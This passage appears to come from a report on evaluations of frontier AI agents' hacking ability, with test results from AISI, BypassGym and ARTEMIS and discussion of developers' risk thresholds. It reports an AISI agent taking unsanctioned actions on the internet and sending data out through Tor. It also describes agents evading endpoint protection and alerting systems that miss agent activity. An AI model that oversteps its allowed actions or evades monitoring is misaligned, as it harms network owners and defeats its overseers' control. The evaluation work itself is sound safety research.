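More attempts would narrow these ranges. To show that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 95% of the time, AISI would need 59 successes in a row. At the median price of $168 per run, those runs would cost about $10,000, which is modest for a government institute.

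However, even 59 successes would apply only to Zero Energy. Suppose a model always defeats half of all company networks and never defeats the other half. Tested twelve times on any one network, it would score either 12 out of 12 or 0 out of 12, and we couldn't tell from either score that it fails at half of all companies. We would learn more about companies in general from one attempt on each of twelve different networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also covers only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test models from other developers.

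### Evasion and endpoint protection

In May 2026, AISI concluded that its evidence did not show how AI would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A few tests have since addressed that question more directly by including the defensive products that companies use or by measuring the skill of avoiding them.

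Irregular's evasion tasks showed the least progress, with Astra scoring 52% and Sol 51%. One possible reason is that evasion gives the attacker little feedback. An agent whose exploit fails can see the crash or error and try again, but an alert usually goes to a defender, and the agent may never learn that it triggered one.

Agents did much better in *BypassGym* (2026), where they received such feedback. They had to write a program that would run on a real Windows machine without the endpoint protection blocking or stopping it. The study tested five lightweight models against six products, using three test payloads. The most successful model passed in 17 of its 18 runs, but only 5 of the 15 runs against the strictest product passed.

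These results are bad news for anyone who relies on such a product alone. They don't show that the agents could complete a whole attack unnoticed, because the task covered one program on one machine. The study's definition of success also allowed a program to set off an alert as long as nothing stopped it, and a good security team might act on that alert.

Endpoint protection can disrupt a whole attack as well as block individual programs. For *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) built an eight-machine Windows network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial product, and attacked it with NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing system. In early trials, alerts from one attack made Defender more sensitive during the next. Defender locked user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero from stealing passwords or moving through the network. NodeZero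 achieved almost nothing in several consecutive runs.

The researchers solved this by clearing the old alerts before each new attack. This let every run start under the same conditions, but in a real intrusion the defender would still have the earlier alerts. A test that resets the defences after each attempt can therefore make repeated attacks look easier than they are. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero. Their study does not show how a frontier model would have fared. Astra might have noticed the locked accounts and changed its approach.

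Defensive products also have large gaps. Prinos and Brush cite earlier research in which the detection rules of three products covered only about half of the techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. Another study they cite found that security teams received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Even when a product detects an attack, the security team may miss the alert among the false ones.

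Zero Energy also had endpoint protection, but the Astra models still succeeded. These tests suggest that automatic defences can disrupt an autonomous attacker but can't be relied on to stop one. No published evaluation has yet tested the Astra models against a professional security team that was free to respond.

### ARTEMIS and the professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on real networks rather than artificial ones. All of them had student-level accounts and looked for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers compared the professionals' work with the first ten hours of work by their own agent system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model directs specialist agents, and another component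 checks their findings.

Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for the damage an attacker could do with it.

| Entrant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
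| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The points system is partly subjective, but the result doesn't depend much on it. ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone, and third on technical difficulty or the number of valid findings.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The version with GPT-5 cost only $18 an hour, but it beat just five of the ten people. Models have become better and cheaper since, so the same comparison today would probably favour the agents more.

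The study also shows that capture-the-flag scores can be a poor guide to performance on a real network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the Cybench tasks and the simpler CyAgent scaffold solved 45.9%, a difference Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the university's network, with both scaffolds again using GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent.

ARTEMIS made mistakes that a person would easily avoid. It reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the page and moved on. But ARTEMIS exploited an old server that none of the professionals did. Modern browsers refused to open the server because its encryption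 was outdated, but ARTEMIS wasn't using a browser.

Lin and colleagues then chose four vulnerabilities that ARTEMIS had missed and gave it hints about them. It found each of the four with at least one level of hint, so its main weakness was noticing where to look rather than carrying out the attack. The test without hints therefore understates what a model could do with a human partner.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The entrants also had to find and report flaws rather than take over the network and stay hidden. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can find flaws in a large, messy, real network, but little evidence of whether they could beat a security team. Ten people took part and each version of ARTEMIS ran once, so the exact ranking could easily have been different.

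AISI has since tested 2026 models on its own *staging environment*, a copy of its working systems used for testing. Every model found something worth fixing. The copy had the same defences as the original, and AISI reports that one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. This is only one product, but it shows that a company can have an alerting system and still miss an AI agent's activity.

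Security monitoring did lead AISI to discover unsanctioned actions its agents took on the open internet in July. The monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Whether defenders notice an agent depends on what it does and what they are watching for.

The UK government has started trying frontier models in its own cyber defence. The government's *When AI leaves the lab* explains that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. More trials in real environments would be valuable, especially if the security team didn't know in advance when the agent would start.

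### How developers turn results into decisions

Developers use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two such thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if it can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI repeated the Critical conditions before it released GPT-6 Astra.

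OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including Sol, as High. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and by September it had concluded that Astra was Critical. Concluding that a model is Critical takes more evidence than being unable to rule it out. If a 20% success rate on some test were enough for Critical, ten failures in a row would not rule it out, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. It makes sense to act on safeguards once Critical cannot be ruled out, instead of waiting for proof.

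OpenAI relied on public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert assessments. A model needs to meet only one condition, and the published evidence fits the second better than the first. OpenAI described successful attacks on one operating system and one browser, which are too few to count as "many" targets, but Astra planned and carried out those attacks with only a goal to work from.

AISI's December results give this classification some outside support. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (Anews, 2026) reports that the researchers considered their findings consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. The support is incomplete because the router error let the agents skip the first stage of the attack. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, but "hardened" could mean either a system with all its protections switched on or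 a whole company with a security team. The evidence that Astra has beaten the first kind of target is much stronger than the evidence that it has beaten the second.

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that testers concentrate instead on the stages of an attack where AI would save attackers the most. This connects a test score more directly to what an attacker would gain, but somebody also has to estimate how much money or time an AI with a given score would save them.

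Anthropic's threshold covers both automating destructive attacks and enhancing them. Testers can study automation by running an agent without human help on a cyber range. Studying enhancement requires trials in which human attackers use the model, and these are still missing for 2026 agents. A developer that tests only how its agents perform alone could therefore miss a model that is mediocre by itself but very useful to a skilled hacker.

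### How much uplift is material?

Several developers' thresholds depend on whether a model gives attackers "significant" or "meaningful" help, but don't specify how much help that is with a number. If a model raised a novice's chance of taking over a hardened network from 0.1% to 1%, one reviewer could reasonably call the increase negligible, and another could conclude that the model had crossed the threshold because the chance rose tenfold.

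The cost-based approach has the same difficulty, because somebody would still have to decide how much a model must save attackers to justify restricting it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that this vagueness was common. The study scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a measurable definition.

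Those scores measure what developers promise in their frameworks, and a developer may be more careful in practice. Some have also revised their frameworks since 2025. Low scores are understandable in a young field, because AI developers don't have decades of accidents to draw on when they set limits, as aircraft makers do. But vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has kept its promises.

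Stelling and colleagues would like developers to pair a measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard for safeguards. For instance, a developer could commit to a rule that if a model lets at least 10% of novices complete a specified attack that fewer than 1% can complete with other tools, its safeguards must stop at least 99% of attempts to use it that way. These numbers are only examples, and people would disagree about them, but they could debate a specific limit, and an outside tester could check whether the model had reached it.

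Such a rule also has to keep the other tools used for comparison the same. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measured risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. If each new model raises novices' success rate by five percentage points over the best rival already on sale, and every developer considers five points negligible, six releases would raise the rate by 30 points without any developer crossing its own threshold.
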